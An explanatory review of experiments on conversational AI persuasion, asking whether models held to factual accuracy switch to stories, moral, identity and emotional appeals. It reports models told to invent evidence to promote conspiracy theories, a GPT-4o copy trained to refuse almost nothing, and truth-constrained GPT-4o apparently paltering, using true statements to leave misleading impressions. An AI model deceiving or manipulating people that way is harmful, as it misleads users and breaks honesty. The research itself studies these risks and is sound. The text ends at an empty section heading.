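# Do AI persuaders turn to stories, moral appeals and emotion when they must stay factual?

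## Why might an AI persuader that must stay factual stop arguing from evidence?

AI persuasion is the use of a conversational AI system to change what a person thinks or does. The system is usually a large language model, a program that has learned to write replies from very large amounts of text. Over several written exchanges, the model argues for a position that somebody chose in advance, such as supporting a policy or donating to a charity. Researchers and governments worry about AI persuasion in large part because one system can hold such conversations with very many people at once.

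Much of the worry about AI persuaders is that they will say false things. An obvious safeguard is a factuality constraint, meaning any rule, prompt or training penalty that discourages a model from making false statements without discouraging true ones. A company could write the rule into the model's instructions, run a fact-checker over each reply before sending it, or train the model with a penalty for every false claim. In place of false claims, the model might use better evidence, or it might argue less from evidence and rely on stories, moral appeals, group identity and emotion, which contain few claims that a fact-checker can check.

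### The hypothesis

An AI persuader that is penalized for falsehood may shift from evidence to other appeals, because only factual claims can turn out false. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that models persuaded best when they packed their conversations with checkable claims. But a persuader that makes more claims also makes more false ones. A model that is right four times in five makes, on average, one false claim in a message of five claims and five in a conversation of twenty-five. In the same experiments, the models that made the most claims also tended to have a lower share of accurate ones.

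Whether a penalty for false claims makes a persuader switch to stories depends on how much each adds after the penalty. Suppose that one more factual claim adds *b* points of persuasion, that it has probability *q* of being false, and that the persuader loses *λ* points for each false claim. On average the claim is worth *b* − *λq*. A sentence of story or moral appeal adds *s* points and carries no penalty if it contains nothing to check, so it is the better choice when *s* > *b* − *λq*. With the invented values *b* = 0.3, *s* = 0.1 and *λ* = 1, the story is better only than claims that have more than a one-in-five chance of being false. A claim with a one-in-twenty chance is still worth 0.25. The penalty therefore removes the claims most likely to be false first, and a persuader with a large stock of safe facts may never need a story. If the safe facts run out and *s* is close to zero, the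 persuader persuades less.

One result suggests that an AI persuader could stay factual and still argue effectively from evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues told one large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary instruction to use information, this raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points. Its estimated persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that chance could explain. False claims look like a by-product of making many claims, in which case a model could drop them and lose little persuasive effect. This is weak evidence, though, because the instruction to fabricate barely changed how much the model got wrong.

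Models also favour evidence by default. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations on everyday questions with five models, and used one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the persuasive techniques in the replies. Without any instruction to persuade, the models used logical appeals in 68.9% of their turns. The figure was 22.6% among the most upvoted human answers to the same questions on Reddit, which used more negative emotion and personal testimony. The models' techniques varied with the subject. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of their turns in conversations about mental health, against 19.6% overall. The users were also simulated, so the study doesn't measure which techniques persuade people.

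### One case in five versions

Suppose a city is considering cutting its speed limit from 30 to 20 mph, and an AI persuader argues for the cut. Each of the five messages below uses a different kind of appeal. The people, places and events in them are invented.

An evidence-based appeal tries to persuade by giving checkable facts, figures, sources or reasoned rebuttal:

> "When a neighbouring city cut its limit to 20 mph, injuries on the affected streets fell from 400 to 300 a year, and the average trip took 40 seconds longer. A car at 30 mph also has more than twice the energy of the same car at 20, so the crashes that still happen do less harm."

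The injury and journey figures are invented. The comparison of energies is ordinary physics, since energy grows with the square of speed.

A narrative appeal persuades through a story about particular people and events, true or invented:

> "Maya is seven. Last spring she ran after a ball on Alder Street, and a driver stopped a metre short of her. He still parks there. He says he thinks about what would have happened if he had been doing 30."

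Moral reframing means arguing for a position in terms of moral values that the listener already holds, so the message depends on who is listening. For somebody who cares a great deal about personal responsibility it might run:

> "You think people should take responsibility for the harm they can do to others. Driving a heavy machine past somebody's front door is a privilege that comes with duties, and slowing down is the least of them."

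For a listener who cared more about fairness, the same persuader would talk about people who own no car and carry the risk anyway.

With an identity appeal, the persuader presents a view or action as what a person like the listener believes or does:

> "People who have lived around here for years look out for one another. They slow down by the school without a sign to remind them. A 20 limit just asks everyone else to drive like a local."

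An emotional appeal works by arousing a feeling such as fear, pity, guilt or anger:

> "Imagine the sound of brakes outside your own house, and then the second of silence after it. You would give anything to have that second back. Please don't wait for it."

The last four are non-evidential appeals, which try to persuade by story, moral value, identity or emotion, with few or no checkable facts. Real messages mix types of appeal. Maya's story is also frightening, and "seven in ten of your neighbours support this" would be an identity appeal that contains a checkable figure.

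Researchers' categories match these only roughly. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each model one of eight instructions at random. One asked for facts and evidence, another for storytelling, and a third for arguments fitted to the listener's moral values. A fourth, on norms, told the model to show that other people, especially similar or important ones, agree with the position, which is close to an identity appeal. A fifth, called deep canvassing, told the model to draw out the person's views before arguing. The other three were a debating style drawn from the British parliament, a free choice among all these strategies, and an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. None of the eight instructions isolated emotion.

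### What a persuader could do under the constraint

Two measurements help distinguish the possible responses. Information density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. Claim accuracy is the share of those claims that a fact-checker rates as accurate. The table illustrates five possible responses using the 20 mph case.

| Response to the constraint | What happens to the 20 mph message | What a researcher would see |
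|---|---|---|
| Fewer but true facts | It keeps the comparison of energies and drops the doubtful injury figures | Lower density, higher accuracy |
| True but one-sided facts | It gives the fall in injuries and leaves out the longer journeys | Density holds up, accuracy is high |
| Vague wording | "Many places have seen real improvements" | Lower density |
| Non-evidential appeals | Maya's story replaces the figures | Lower density, more story, moral, identity or emotional content |
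| Less persuasion | The case gets weaker and nothing replaces what it lost | A smaller effect on opinion |

The hypothesis concerns the non-evidential response, so confirming it requires reading what the model wrote. A drop in information density would not be enough, because a model that kept only its safest facts or became vague would show the same drop. High accuracy also does not guarantee that the listener ends up well informed. A person who hears about the injuries but not the journeys may conclude that the change has no downside for drivers. That conclusion is an implied belief, which is something a listener comes to think is true from a message, whether or not the message states it.

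### Forbidding facts, requiring true ones, and training against false ones

Three experimental set-ups are easy to confuse here, and a result from one of them does not carry over to the others.

In some experiments, researchers forbid the model from using facts. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) told the model in one version of a conversation about conspiracy theories to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. If the model tells stories under such an instruction, that shows it followed the instruction. Researchers can still learn which substitutes the model uses and how much of the persuasive effect remains when it relies on them, which amounts to an estimate of *s* in the algebra above.

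In a different set-up, the AI may use facts, but they must be true. Researchers either put this rule in the prompt or use a checker that blocks false statements before the person reads them. Because the AI can still argue from evidence, a shift to stories would support the hypothesis, at least for that model and prompt. The rule doesn't change the model itself, and the effect ends when researchers remove the rule.

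The third case is training, in which developers score many replies, adding points for persuasion and subtracting points for falsehood, and adjust the model so that high-scoring replies become more common. Hackenburg and colleagues built something close to the first half of this. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how far a reply would move the person. They then had the persuader write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. If that score included a penalty for falsehood, Maya's story could beat a risky statistic that would have moved the person slightly further, even though nobody had told the model to tell stories. Unlike choosing among replies, training changes the underlying model, so a habit of telling stories would carry over into later conversations, including those that nobody checks.

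### How to read a persuasion experiment

The experiments share a similar design, and the one by Hackenburg and colleagues is typical. They recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and assigned each person a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. The researchers then randomly assigned most of them to talk with a model that argued for a set position, for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, and others to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone rated the same statements again.

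The main measure is the percentage-point effect (pp), which is the difference in average agreement, or in the share of people who act, between those who met the persuader and a comparison group. In an invented example, support for the 20 mph limit starts at an average of 50 in both groups and ends at 60 among those who talked with the model and 51 in a control group that met no persuader. The effect is 9 pp, because support also rose by one point in the control group. If 12% of those who talked with the model sign a petition and 9% of the control group do, the effect is 3 pp.

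Percentage points are easy to mistake for per cent. In one comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 percentage points further than a 200-word message by the same model. That made the conversation 41% more persuasive, because the message had a modest effect.

A control group matters most when researchers select people for holding a strong view, because people who happen to give an unusually high rating once tend to give a lower one the next time (regression to the mean). Costello and colleagues admitted only people who rated their conspiracy theory at 50 or higher. In their second study, a control group that chatted with an AI about firefighters, the medical system, or cats and dogs still lowered its ratings by 1.4 points on average. The group that heard counterarguments lowered its ratings by 14.6 points, so the counterarguments account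 for about 13 points. Their first study had no such control group. Its results can be used to rank the versions of the conversation, but the fall in belief under each version includes whatever would have happened anyway.

A storytelling prompt may do worse than a plain instruction to persuade but still move people well away from the control group. Most ratings were taken minutes after the conversation. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. The participants were paid volunteers, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether people would sit through a long political argument with a chatbot in ordinary life.

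### Careful thought and quick cues

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the elaboration likelihood model of persuasion in 1981, using "elaboration" to mean thinking a message through. When people have both the motivation and the ability to think, they weigh the arguments, which the model calls the central route to persuasion. When they lack either, they take the peripheral route and go by simple cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise. According to *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* (Petty and Briñol, 2008), attitudes that come from careful thought last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour more accurately. Facts and stories may not map neatly onto the two routes.

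The two routes describe how the listener processes a message, so the same message can persuade through either one. Petty and Briñol give the number of arguments as an example. Adding weak reasons helps with people who are not thinking hard, because they may just count the arguments and agree more when there are more of them, but it hurts with people who are thinking hard and judge each argument. A chatbot that recites twenty-five facts might therefore persuade by their quality or by their quantity. If it persuades by quantity, a persuader that must stay factual could keep its effect by listing many true but trivial facts, and would have little use for stories.

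Emotion and moral values can also persuade in different ways, depending on how much thought a listener gives the message. If she gives it little thought, she may assume that anything linked to her values must be good. If she thinks more, the same link can influence which considerations come to mind, or she can examine it as a reason. A fact-checker can't verify the claim that driving past someone's door carries duties, but a careful listener can weigh it and accept or reject it. Moral reframing and identity appeals are both ways of matching a message to its recipient. Teeny, Siev and colleagues (2021) reviewed such techniques and found that matching usually helps persuasion but sometimes backfires.

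One objection to this flexibility, listed in AURA Lab's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, is that if one feature can serve as argument, cue or bias, almost any result fits the theory after the fact. But a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter, which pooled 134 effects from earlier research, broadly supported the theory's central prediction, according to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*.

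Stories fit the scheme worst. Slater, Rouner and Long (2006), in *Television Dramas and Support for Controversial Public Policies*, argued that people absorbed in a story pay close attention, as on the central route, yet hardly argue back, because doing so is incompatible with being absorbed. They showed 178 American students one of two television dramas. An episode of *Law & Order* about a brutal murder shifted support for the death penalty. How liberal or conservative students were predicted their view of the death penalty in the comparison group, but not among those who had seen the episode. The other drama, about a woman who loses her home after her female partner dies, did not shift support for gay marriage. Kane (2017), in *Don't judge a book by its author*, points out that stories also have argument-like parts, such as a chain of cause and effect, which people can examine carefully.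 In Maya's story, the driver stopped in time because he was going slowly, and a listener can ask whether that is generally true. Slater and colleagues' account suggests that fewer will ask, although four sentences from a chatbot may not absorb people as a 35-minute drama does.

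## What does an AI persuader do when it is told not to use facts?

The most direct observation comes from the first of two experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which GPT-4 had to talk people out of a conspiracy theory without using evidence or reasoning. It used more analogies, stories and appeals to empathy than in the ordinary conversation, and belief fell by roughly a third as much. A model allowed to use true evidence could behave differently.

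### One conversation in eight versions

In 2024 the same team found that a conversation with an AI model lowers belief in conspiracy theories. They designed the new experiment to find out why. The model might be supplying good counterevidence, people might be deferring to a machine that seems neutral, or a polite exchange might make them less defensive. The fall in belief might also come from how the researchers measured it. So they changed one feature of the conversation at a time and looked for a version that no longer lowered belief.

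Each of the 1,290 American adults in the analysis described a conspiracy theory they found credible and what had convinced them. GPT-4 condensed each person's answers into one sentence, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The average rating was 81.8. The person then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 and rated the sentence again. The falls in the table are simple differences between the two ratings.

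| Version | What the researchers changed | People | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: GPT-4 argued with reasons and evidence | 333 | 10.9 |
| No Facts | GPT-4 had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
| Just-the-Facts | GPT-4 had to inform and not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Concise | GPT-4 had to keep its messages as short as it could while still persuading | 137 | 13.8 |
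| Overt | People learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | People expected a debate with the AI | 131 | 11.9 |
| Abstracted Summary | The sentence that people rated left out their own evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
| Belief-First Rating | People gave their first rating before they explained their reasons in detail | 137 | 10.3 |

Only the No Facts version differed credibly from the baseline, by 7.2 points after adjusting for starting belief (plausible range 2.8 to 11.4). Among people who began above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5% ended below it after the baseline conversation and 5.7% after the No Facts conversation.

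### Did the researchers ask for stories?

The published No Facts prompt does not mention stories, analogies, feelings or empathy. If it had suggested them, the change in GPT-4's messages would show only that it follows instructions. The prompt keeps the baseline's goal of persuading the user "very effectively" to give up the theory, but bans "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations, and/or reason-based persuasion strategies". It also requires GPT-4 to make clear that it believes the theory is false.

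Costello and colleagues recruited people in two waves, and two sentences of the No Facts prompt differed between waves. GPT-4's messages had similar profiles in both, but scored somewhat higher on empathy and lower on rapport in the second.

GPT-4 therefore chose the substitutes itself, but it had few options. The ban covers reasoning as well as facts, so even a moral argument that offers reasons would break it. That leaves little besides stories, feelings, warmth and the authority of others. GPT-4 rarely appealed to authority, although the ban does not mention sources or experts. GPT-4o, which rated the messages, found credible sources in 2% of the first messages in the No Facts version, against 80% in the baseline, and appeals to expert consensus in 3%, against 63%. GPT-4 may have treated citations as a kind of evidence.

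In the Just-the-Facts prompt, the researchers asked GPT-4 for accurate information about the state of the evidence and dropped the goal of persuading. Its use of stories barely changed. This doesn't test the hypothesis about factuality constraints, because a model with no goal of persuading has no reason to look for a substitute.

### What GPT-4 wrote instead

To compare the messages, the researchers used a list of 16 persuasion strategies from their 2024 work. They had asked GPT-4 Turbo ten times how it would talk somebody out of a conspiracy belief and kept the strategies that appeared in at least half of the answers. For the new experiment, GPT-4o read each conversation and rated how much each message used each strategy (none, low, moderate or high), one strategy at a time. The main analysis uses the ratings of GPT-4's first message to each person.

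Many of the strategies overlap. For example, a message that cites a credible source often also appeals to expert consensus. The researchers therefore used principal component analysis, which combines ratings that rise and fall together into a few scores. Five of these scores captured 76% of the variation in the 16 ratings.

The table compares the No Facts version with the baseline on each component, in standard deviations (SD). One SD is roughly how far a typical conversation's score is from the average. The last column shows how much further belief fell among people whose conversation scored one SD higher on that component, holding constant the version of the conversation and the other four components.

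| Component | Strategies that it combines | No Facts against baseline | Extra fall in belief per SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts & Evidence | Contradicting evidence, alternative explanations, logical flaws, critical thinking | 1.90 SD lower | 4.9 points |
| Sources & Experts | Credible sources, expert consensus, further resources | 0.77 SD lower | 3.2 points |
| Rapport / Common Ground | Respect, shared values, patience, attention to the feelings behind the belief | No detectable difference | None detectable |
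| Stories / Metaphors / Examples | Stories, anecdotes, examples, analogies | 1.83 SD higher | None detectable |
| Harms & Empathy | Concern for other people, harms of conspiracy beliefs | 0.58 SD higher | None detectable |

The rise in Harms & Empathy came entirely from empathy. GPT-4 asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11, in 91% of first messages in the No Facts version, compared with 54% in the baseline. It mentioned harms less often, in 19% of first messages compared with 33% in the baseline.

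The Stories component covers analogies and metaphors as well as stories. Many of GPT-4's stories and analogies were about false beliefs in general. In the list of strategies, the closest entry to moral reframing is finding common ground in shared beliefs or values. The list has no entry for identity appeals, so GPT-4 might have appealed to people as patriots or parents without these ratings showing it.

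A second analysis used GPT-4.1 to extract the specific factual claims from every message and Gemini 3 Flash to sort them into six types. The baseline conversations averaged 26.2 claims and the No Facts conversations 7.1, a 73% drop. The largest loss was in specific empirical claims, which are concrete, checkable statements about events, records or physical evidence. GPT-4 made 0.7 of these per conversation in the No Facts version and about 13 in the other versions. Nearly half of the claims in the No Facts conversations were definitions or background that did little to settle the question.

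GPT-4 made about as many moral and political judgements per conversation in the No Facts condition as in the baseline. Multiplying their share of claims by the total number of claims gives about 1.6 per No Facts conversation and 1.8 per baseline conversation. Their share rose from 6.9% to 22.4% because most of the other claims disappeared. The count is incomplete, because the extraction left out opinions and general rhetoric, and an exhortation such as "please think of the families" contains no claim to extract.

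### What the substitution cost

It is unclear how much of the 3.8-point fall in belief came from the stories and the empathy. Subtracting the 1.4-point drift in the control group of the team's second experiment leaves about 2.4 points for No Facts and 9.5 for the baseline, so No Facts had about a quarter of the ordinary effect. This is a rough estimate because the second experiment used different participants and a newer model, GPT-5.2. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.8-point fall also begins at 1.4, so drift alone could explain nearly all of it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, wrote that the effect disappeared when the AI gave no counterevidence. The data are compatible with that or with a small remaining effect.

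Stories may not explain even the effect that remained in the No Facts conversation. GPT-4 told people plainly that their theory was false, and those who trust AI might simply have believed it. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments using the ordinary, evidence-based conversation, each extra step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI was associated with an effect 2.1 points larger. Among people who rated their theory as very or extremely important to their view of the world, the No Facts conversation lowered belief by only 1.6 points, compared with 8.0 points for the other seven versions pooled. The No Facts average comes from 33 people, and the uncertainty around it runs from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 4.4.

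The last column of the component table supports the same conclusion, because only evidence and sources were associated with larger falls in belief. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between versions, because the researchers randomly assigned people to versions of the conversation, but GPT-4 decided how many stories each person got. Perhaps it told more stories to people who had given it little to rebut, and such people may be harder or easier to persuade for other reasons. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that their claim-level analyses are observational, and that the link between strategies and belief change is consistent with a causal explanation but does not demonstrate one.

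The way storytelling was measured also weakens the finding that stories didn't predict belief change. To test that link, the researchers recomputed the five components using only the people in the final analysis. For four components, the new scores correlated with the old ones at .90 or higher, but for stories the correlation was only .51. This was partly because the new story score gave more weight to questions that prompt people to examine their beliefs, so it mixes storytelling with asking questions.

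The statistical model also fits the No Facts conversations poorly. Based on their low scores on evidence and sources and their high scores on stories, it predicts that they would do 16 points worse than the baseline, a loss larger than the baseline's whole effect. They did about 8 points worse. The researchers point out that these conversations score so far below the others on Facts & Evidence that the model is extending a trend well past most of the data.

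The Just-the-Facts and Concise versions give firmer evidence about what a persuader can leave out, because the researchers assigned them at random. GPT-4 cut most of its warmth in both, with its Rapport score falling by 1.42 SD in Just-the-Facts and 1.12 SD in Concise. The Concise conversations had about half as many words as the baseline (588 against 1,226) and a third fewer claims. Neither version was detectably less persuasive than the baseline. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so a modest loss could have gone undetected. However, the researchers put the probability that each version kept at least half of the baseline effect above 99%.

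A persuader that wants to avoid false claims could drop a third of its claims, which would also remove some of the risky ones. It could probably be this brief without losing much of its effect, whereas GPT-4 lost most of its effect when it gave up evidence and reasoning altogether. The number of facts may not be what matters. Within each version of the conversation, messages with more specific empirical claims scored slightly lower on Facts & Evidence, the component most closely linked to belief change. That score reflects how heavily the message relied on rebutting the person's own reasons, and one well-chosen fact can rebut them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded best when they made many claims, but they studied policy issues, where people may have fewer specific reasons for a model to rebut.

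The size of the loss also depends on what the prompt removed. Costello and colleagues warn that it removed several features that normally go together, including specific facts, citations and precise claims, so "facts" here refers to all of them. The prompt also banned reasoning. The 7-point gap therefore cannot be divided between the loss of facts and the loss of argument. A model allowed to reason from premises the listener already accepted might have kept more of its effect.

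A conspiracy belief is a belief about what happened, and sympathy for the families of people who died on 9/11 is not a reason to think the official account is true. Stories might be more persuasive on questions that depend partly on values and loyalty, such as whom to vote for.

### The same ban in two elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested the ban on facts with voters in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. The group includes Costello, Pennycook and Rand, so some of the same people ran this test in a new setting. The researchers randomly assigned each voter to talk with an AI that argued for one of two leading candidates. Before the 2025 Canadian federal election, the candidates were Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and evidence with about half of the 1,530 participants. Before the Polish presidential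 election that year, the candidates were Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki, and each of the 2,118 participants talked with one of four versions of the AI: the ordinary one, one without facts, one that did not personalize its arguments, and one that the researchers called non-specific.

Participants rated their preference between the two candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Lin and colleagues measured the gap between people who talked with an AI arguing for one candidate and people who talked with an AI arguing for the other. The effect therefore combines shifts in opposite directions, and it would have been smaller if they had compared either group with people who talked with no persuader.

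In Canada, the gap was 10.0 points with the ordinary AI and 4.2 points with the AI told not to use facts. In Poland, it shrank from 9.9 points to 2.2. The ban made both sides' AIs less persuasive by similar amounts. For a voter with an average starting preference, the effect fell by 2.8 points for the pro-Carney AI and 3.1 for the pro-Poilievre AI. In Poland, it fell by 3.5 points for the pro-Trzaskowski AI and 4.2 for the pro-Nawrocki AI.

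In the other two Polish versions, the gap was smaller than with the ordinary AI, by 1.6 points without personalization and 1.8 points in the non-specific version, but chance could explain either difference. As with conspiracy beliefs, the only change that clearly weakened the AI was taking away its facts. In Canada, Lin and colleagues also ran the ordinary conversation on GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models and found no detectable difference in how well they persuaded, so the effect does not depend on one company's model.

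The results for stated vote choice were less consistent. In Canada, people who had talked with the pro-Poilievre AI were 9.8 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who had talked with the pro-Carney AI. When the AIs were told not to use facts, the difference was 2.9 points. The drop for Carney, from 8.4 points to 4.4, could be due to chance. In Poland, the ban made no detectable difference to first-round vote choice. When the researchers asked about a run-off between the two men, the AI's effect on votes for Nawrocki dropped from 13.3 points to 5.5, but that drop was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

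These effect sizes don't show what the AI used in place of facts. The 4.2 points that remained in Canada could have come from stories, shared values, warmth or plain praise of the candidate. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, and it is not clear that an AI would have the same influence in a real campaign.

| Experiment | Effect of the ordinary conversation | Effect without facts | Share that remained |
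|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy beliefs, United States (Costello and colleagues) | 10.9 | 3.8 | 35% |
| Candidate preference, Canada (Lin and colleagues) | 10.0 | 4.2 | 41% |
| Candidate preference, Poland (Lin and colleagues) | 9.9 | 2.2 | 22% |

The points in the three rows are not directly comparable, because the first row includes any change that would have happened anyway and the other two compare opposing persuaders. The shares are a rough guide to how much persuasion remains without facts. Stories may fare a little better in elections than with conspiracy theories, but the Polish result is lower than the American one, so the evidence does not establish this.

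The shares also suggest that if a conversation without evidence keeps between 22% and 41% of the effect, a persuader would do better without evidence only when the expected penalty for falsehood exceeds roughly 60 to 80% of the reward for an evidence-based conversation. The threshold could be lower for other models. GPT-4 improvised its stories in response to a ban, and a model trained to persuade through stories might keep more of the effect.

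## What happens when facts are allowed but must be true?

In the experiment that comes closest to testing the hypothesis, researchers told GPT-4o to argue only with accurate claims. It made factual claims almost as often as it did without the rule, and far fewer of them were false. The rule only slightly reduced its persuasive effect when it argued against conspiracy theories, but removed most of the effect when it argued for them. When told to argue for them, it sometimes argued against them instead, and otherwise it seems to have picked true facts that left a misleading impression. The researchers did not measure whether it also told more stories.

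### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned each person to talk with a model that argued for or against the theory, then had them rate their belief again.

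The researchers ran this experiment with three versions of GPT-4o, recruiting new people each time. In two versions, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. One of these was the standard model, and the other was a copy that the researchers' partners at FAR.AI had trained to refuse almost nothing. For the third version, the researchers used the standard model without this permission and told it that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade. A separate model with web access scored the central factual claims from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring below 40 as false.

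| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief (points) | False claims when arguing against it | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, may invent evidence | 26.5% | 13.6 | 11.8% | 12.1 |
| Standard, may invent evidence | 22.8% | 11.9 | 4.5% | 12.9 |
| Standard, must be truthful | 5.9% | 4.6 | 4.0% | 11.0 |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it was about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at correcting one. When it was required to be truthful, it was less than half as good at spreading one. It was also slightly less effective at correcting one, but chance could explain that difference.

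Participants were not randomly assigned between the second and third rows. Those in the third row were about eleven years younger on average, and the researchers did not preregister an analysis plan for that version. They also withdrew the permission to lie and added the demand for truth at the same time. The comparison within the third row is stronger because which side participants heard was randomly assigned. An unusual sample could produce that gap only if its members were hard to talk into conspiracy theories but easy to talk out of them.

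### What GPT-4o did under the rule

GPT-4o did not try to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where researchers had told it to. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model had often started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points among people in those conversations.

Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker effect largely to these changes of side, but their figures suggest that the changes explain the smaller part of it. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's with permission to lie. If it had argued for the theory that effectively in every conversation, belief would have risen by about 7.6 points instead of 4.6. The changes of side therefore account for about 3 points of the lost effect, and weaker persuasion in the remaining conversations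 for about 4. This split is rough, partly because GPT-4o may have been more willing to argue for theories with more truth in them.

The wording of the rule may also have encouraged the model to change sides. The researchers asked for truthful *arguments* and for logical as well as factual accuracy. A model could reasonably take that to rule out arguing for a false conclusion, even if every sentence was accurate. A fact-checker that blocks false sentences one by one would not give the model this reason to change sides.

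In the conversations where GPT-4o kept promoting the theory, the researchers think it was paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. In an example that is not from the study, a persuader could tell someone who suspects the Moon landings were staged that NASA probably erased its original recordings of the first moonwalk. That claim would pass a fact-check, but if the persuader leaves out that copies of the television broadcast survive, the listener may wrongly suppose that NASA was hiding something.

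The evidence for paltering is indirect, because the researchers did not measure how often GPT-4o left out context. They infer it because belief rose although most of the claims were accurate, and because false claims do not seem to have been necessary even when the model was free to make them. When the standard model was allowed to lie, belief rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, almost the same as the 11.9-point average. In the most accurate quarter under the truth rule, it rose by 5.1 points. The model still made some false claims under that rule. At about twelve central claims per conversation, a 5.9% rate means that roughly two conversations in three contained a false one, if the false claims were evenly spread.

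Neither this study nor the other truth-related experiments below measured how the mix of appeals changed under a truth requirement. The researchers counted and checked claims but did not rate the messages for stories, moral appeals, identity or emotion, so the experiment cannot directly confirm or rule out the hypothesis.

GPT-4o made an average of 12.6 central claims per conversation when it was allowed to lie and 12.0 under the truth rule, counting both sides of the argument, and wrote about 1,250 words per conversation in both cases. Even if the whole decline came from the conversations in favour of the theories, GPT-4o would have made only about 1.2 fewer claims in each of those. When Costello and colleagues banned evidence and reasoning in their earlier experiment, the number of claims fell by 73%. GPT-4o clearly did not replace its evidence with stories to that extent under the truth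 rule. It could still have added stories to its facts, or told one where it used to make a single doubtful claim.

### What a persuader loses by dropping false claims

The truth rule made GPT-4o less persuasive when it argued for theories that are nearly all false. On ordinary policy questions, the rule might have a much smaller effect, because false claims seem to add little to persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B was no more persuasive when told to fabricate evidence than when given the ordinary instruction to use information. The fabricating version talked with 1,840 people, and the uncertainty around the difference runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.3, so any benefit from the instruction to lie was small. The ordinary instruction told the model to lead with compelling evidence and cite specific studies, but it did not require accuracy. The experiment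 did not test a strict truth rule, which might have a different effect.

The researchers also estimated how opinion change varied with the number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones across all their randomized conditions. In the last of the three studies that make up their research, each additional accurate claim was associated with about 0.31 points more persuasion. The figure for an inaccurate claim was 0.30 points lower, or almost zero. In the second study, the figures were 0.49 points for an accurate claim and 0.14 for an inaccurate one, although chance could explain the gap. These are associations between conditions that also differ in other ways. A weaker model, for example, may both make more mistakes and argue less well.

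A rough calculation suggests that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, would keep most of its effect if it made only accurate claims. When the researchers told it to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. Deleting the inaccurate ones would leave about 15, which is still more than the fewer than 10 claims it made in total under the other instructions. Across the instructions, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. If each of the nine or ten deleted claims added that much, the model would lose about 3 points of its average 11.8-point effect, and it would lose nothing if inaccurate claims don't add to persuasion.

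A truth rule might also make a persuader say less overall. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with elite competitive debaters on UK policy issues. In one study, they slowed the AI to the debaters' typing speed and held its replies to about 51 words on average, compared with 294 in an earlier study without the limits. The limited AI moved opinion 4.2 points less than the unlimited one, a loss of roughly 30%. It still matched debaters who had spent about eight hours studying how the AI had beaten them. The limits affected both speed and length, so the loss cannot be attributed to missing facts alone.

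### Accuracy can rise without a loss of persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues unintentionally made two models more accurate through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further to imitate examples. The examples were 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from their first study. The researchers excluded conversations with the six least persuasive models, then kept the quarter of the rest in which people's views had shifted furthest beyond what their starting views and backgrounds would predict.

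Training two sizes of Llama 3.1 on these examples raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points. Persuasion rose by 0.26 points, which could be chance. The researchers had selected the examples for persuasiveness, not accuracy. Accuracy probably rose because the six discarded models were mostly small, and smaller models in these experiments tended to make more inaccurate claims, so the trained models had more accurate conversations to imitate.

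Choosing the most persuasive of a dozen candidate replies had the opposite effect on accuracy, lowering the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points while raising persuasion by 2.32 points. If the effects of the two methods simply add up, a model that received both would be about 2.7 points more accurate and 2.6 points more persuasive than one that received neither. Persuasion and accuracy therefore do not have to trade off at a fixed rate. The result shows that a model can become more accurate without becoming less persuasive, but because neither method rewarded truth or penalized falsehood, it does not show how a model would respond if accuracy were part of its score.

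### How models differ

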